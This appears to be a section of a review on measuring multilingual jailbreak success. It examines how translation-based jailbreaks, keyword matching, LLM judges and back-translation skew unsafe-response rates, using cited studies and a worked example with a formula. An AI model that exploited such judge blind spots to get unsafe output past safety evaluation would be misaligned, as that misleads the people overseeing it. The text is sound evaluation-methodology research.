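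In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) say that the first few sentences of the model's response made the replication look like a success. After reading the rest, they concluded that the method was "at best only partially successful".

The re-examination covered one of the 520 requests, so it doesn't provide a corrected rate for Scots Gaelic. It also doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, because vague responses can still be on topic. The vagueness could have come from GPT-4's limited Scots Gaelic or from Google's translation of the prompt or the responses.

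Souly and colleagues tested automated judges against five people's ratings of 1,361 responses to prompts made with 17 jailbreak methods, including translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated harm by an average of 0.48, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by only 0.01.

Keyword matching's ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric. Overestimating every method by the same amount would not have changed their ranking, so keyword matching must have overrated some methods much more than others. It could also overestimate two translators' unsafe rates by different amounts if one of them produced more confusing prompts.

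Another of their experiments suggests a way to measure that confusion. They sent the altered prompts to Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behavior. Dolphin rarely refuses, so differences in the quality of its answers mostly reflect how well it can understand and carry out the requests. If researchers sent it two translators' versions of the same prompts and it gave worse answers to one version, that translation would probably have lost meaning or clarity.

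### Two judges in MM-ART

Keyword matching is easy to criticize, but two language models that both look for unsafe content can also disagree widely. Singhania and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to score MM-ART's conversations, giving both judges the same instructions.

After five turns, the average unsafe rate was 54.7% when Claude judged the responses and 11.2% when Llama Guard did. The researchers checked some conversations by hand and found that Llama Guard was usually right when it flagged a response but missed many unsafe ones. Their finding that models were less safe in languages with non-Latin alphabets held with either judge.

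Smaller differences might disappear with a different judge. The small gaps in unsafe rates between native speakers' and Amazon Translate's prompts are based on Claude's labels. If Llama Guard had caught a fifth of the unsafe responses to each version, a five-point gap would have shrunk to about one point, which would have been too small to detect with 712 pairs of responses per language.

If one translator's softer wording led to milder but still unsafe responses, Llama Guard would probably miss more of them than it would with other translators' prompts. This would exaggerate how much safer the model was with the softer prompts.

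### Judging the original or a translation

XSafety and MM-ART translated responses into English before judging them. In their ten-language study of November 2025, Atil and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the original responses instead, because in preliminary experiments its labels were more accurate without translation.

They don't publish the results of those experiments, but they report that native speakers labeled 100 responses in each language except Swahili. Agreement scores ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

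Nawal and colleagues show how much the choice matters. GPT-4o first judged responses in the original language, then judged them again with the same rubric after NLLB had translated them into English. The table gives the results for responses to translated requests.

| Language | Responses | Same label both times | Harmful in the original | Harmful in English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
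| Swahili | 148 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Lao | 75 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

The samples deliberately include both harmful and harmless responses, so the share labelled harmful isn't an estimate of the overall harm rate. In all four languages, GPT-4o labelled more responses harmful after translation, and the increase was statistically significant in Igbo and Swahili.

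GPT-4o may have recognized harm in English that it missed in Igbo, or NLLB may have turned garbled Igbo into clearer and more useful English. No native speaker labeled these responses, so we can't tell which set of labels is better. Many disagreements were over borderline cases. With a stricter cutoff for harm, agreement in Igbo and Swahili was about 90% or higher.

The engine used to translate the responses can also affect how they are labelled. For 73 Igbo responses, the researchers obtained English translations from Microsoft's engine as well as from NLLB. GPT-4o gave both translations the same label for only 72.6% of the responses.

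The same study also tested the effect of having a different LLM translate the requests. Across the four commercial models, the average share of harmful answers fell by 5.3 points in Hindi and rose by 0.3 points in Igbo. Back-translating the responses changed the Igbo rate by 10.5 points, far more than retranslating the requests did. The comparison is rough because the two checks used different sets of responses, and the second includes only cases where a model had opened the web page.

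Back-translation can make a translator effect harder to detect even if it favors neither translator. Suppose it randomly changed 28% of the Igbo labels, and the two translators' prompts always drew responses with the same true label. About 40% of the pairs would still appear discordant, and by the earlier formula, a study would need about 1,250 pairs to reliably detect a five-point effect. Real errors are probably less random, because responses to two versions of the same request will often be similar.

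Back-translation can also create a gap between translators' unsafe rates when the target model answers some prompts in English, since those responses need no translation. In Nawal and colleagues' study, the small open models answered 71% of Igbo and Swahili requests in English. Suppose a model answered 70% of one translator's Igbo prompts in English but 50% of the other's. If back-translation added 10.5 points to the unsafe rate among Igbo responses, it would add about 3 points to the first translator's overall rate and about 5 to the second's. This would create a gap of about two points even if the model behaved equally safely on both sets of prompts.

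### When a judge's errors cancel

An invented example shows when a judge's mistakes affect two translators equally and when they don't. Three translators translate the same 100 prompts for the same target model. For all three, the judge labels 90% of harmful responses, 80% of irrelevant responses and 2% of refusals as unsafe.

| Translator | Harmful | Irrelevant | Refusals | Unsafe rate the judge reports |
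|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 75 | 23.5% |
| B | 12 | 5 | 83 | 16.5% |
| C | 12 | 14 | 74 | 23.5% |

The true gap between translators A and B is 8 points, and the judge's scores show 7. The judge's errors nearly cancel because both translators' prompts drew the same number of irrelevant responses. The scores also show a 7-point gap between B and C, where none exists, and no gap between A and C, although A's prompts drew 8 more harmful responses than C's.

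We can separate the real effect from the error by writing h, i and r for the shares of harmful responses, irrelevant responses and refusals that the judge labels unsafe:

reported gap = (h − r) × gap in harmful responses + (i − r) × gap in irrelevant responses

With the judge in the example, this is 0.88 times the first gap plus 0.78 times the second. The first term slightly understates the true translator effect. The second is entirely error, and it disappears only if both translators' prompts produce equally many irrelevant responses or the judge labels irrelevant responses unsafe as often as refusals. A judge that labeled only 2% of irrelevant responses unsafe would give unsafe rates of 19.6% for A and 12.6% for both B and C.

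*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a simpler formula with two error rates, one for successful responses and one for all others. It warns that the ranking of two attacks can reverse if these error rates differ between them. In the example, the judge wrongly flags 6.4% of B's harmless responses and 14.4% of C's, even though it treats each kind of response the same way for both translators. Using the same judge therefore doesn't guarantee that the errors cancel.

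With this judge, a gap of one to five points in unsafe rate between human and machine translations could come entirely from a difference of about one to six points in the rate of irrelevant responses. Explaining the average gap of 12.8 points between M2M100 and Google Translate in the same way would require a difference of about 16 points.

The separate label for invalid responses in the MultiJail study reduces this risk, unless the judge confuses irrelevant responses with harmful ones.
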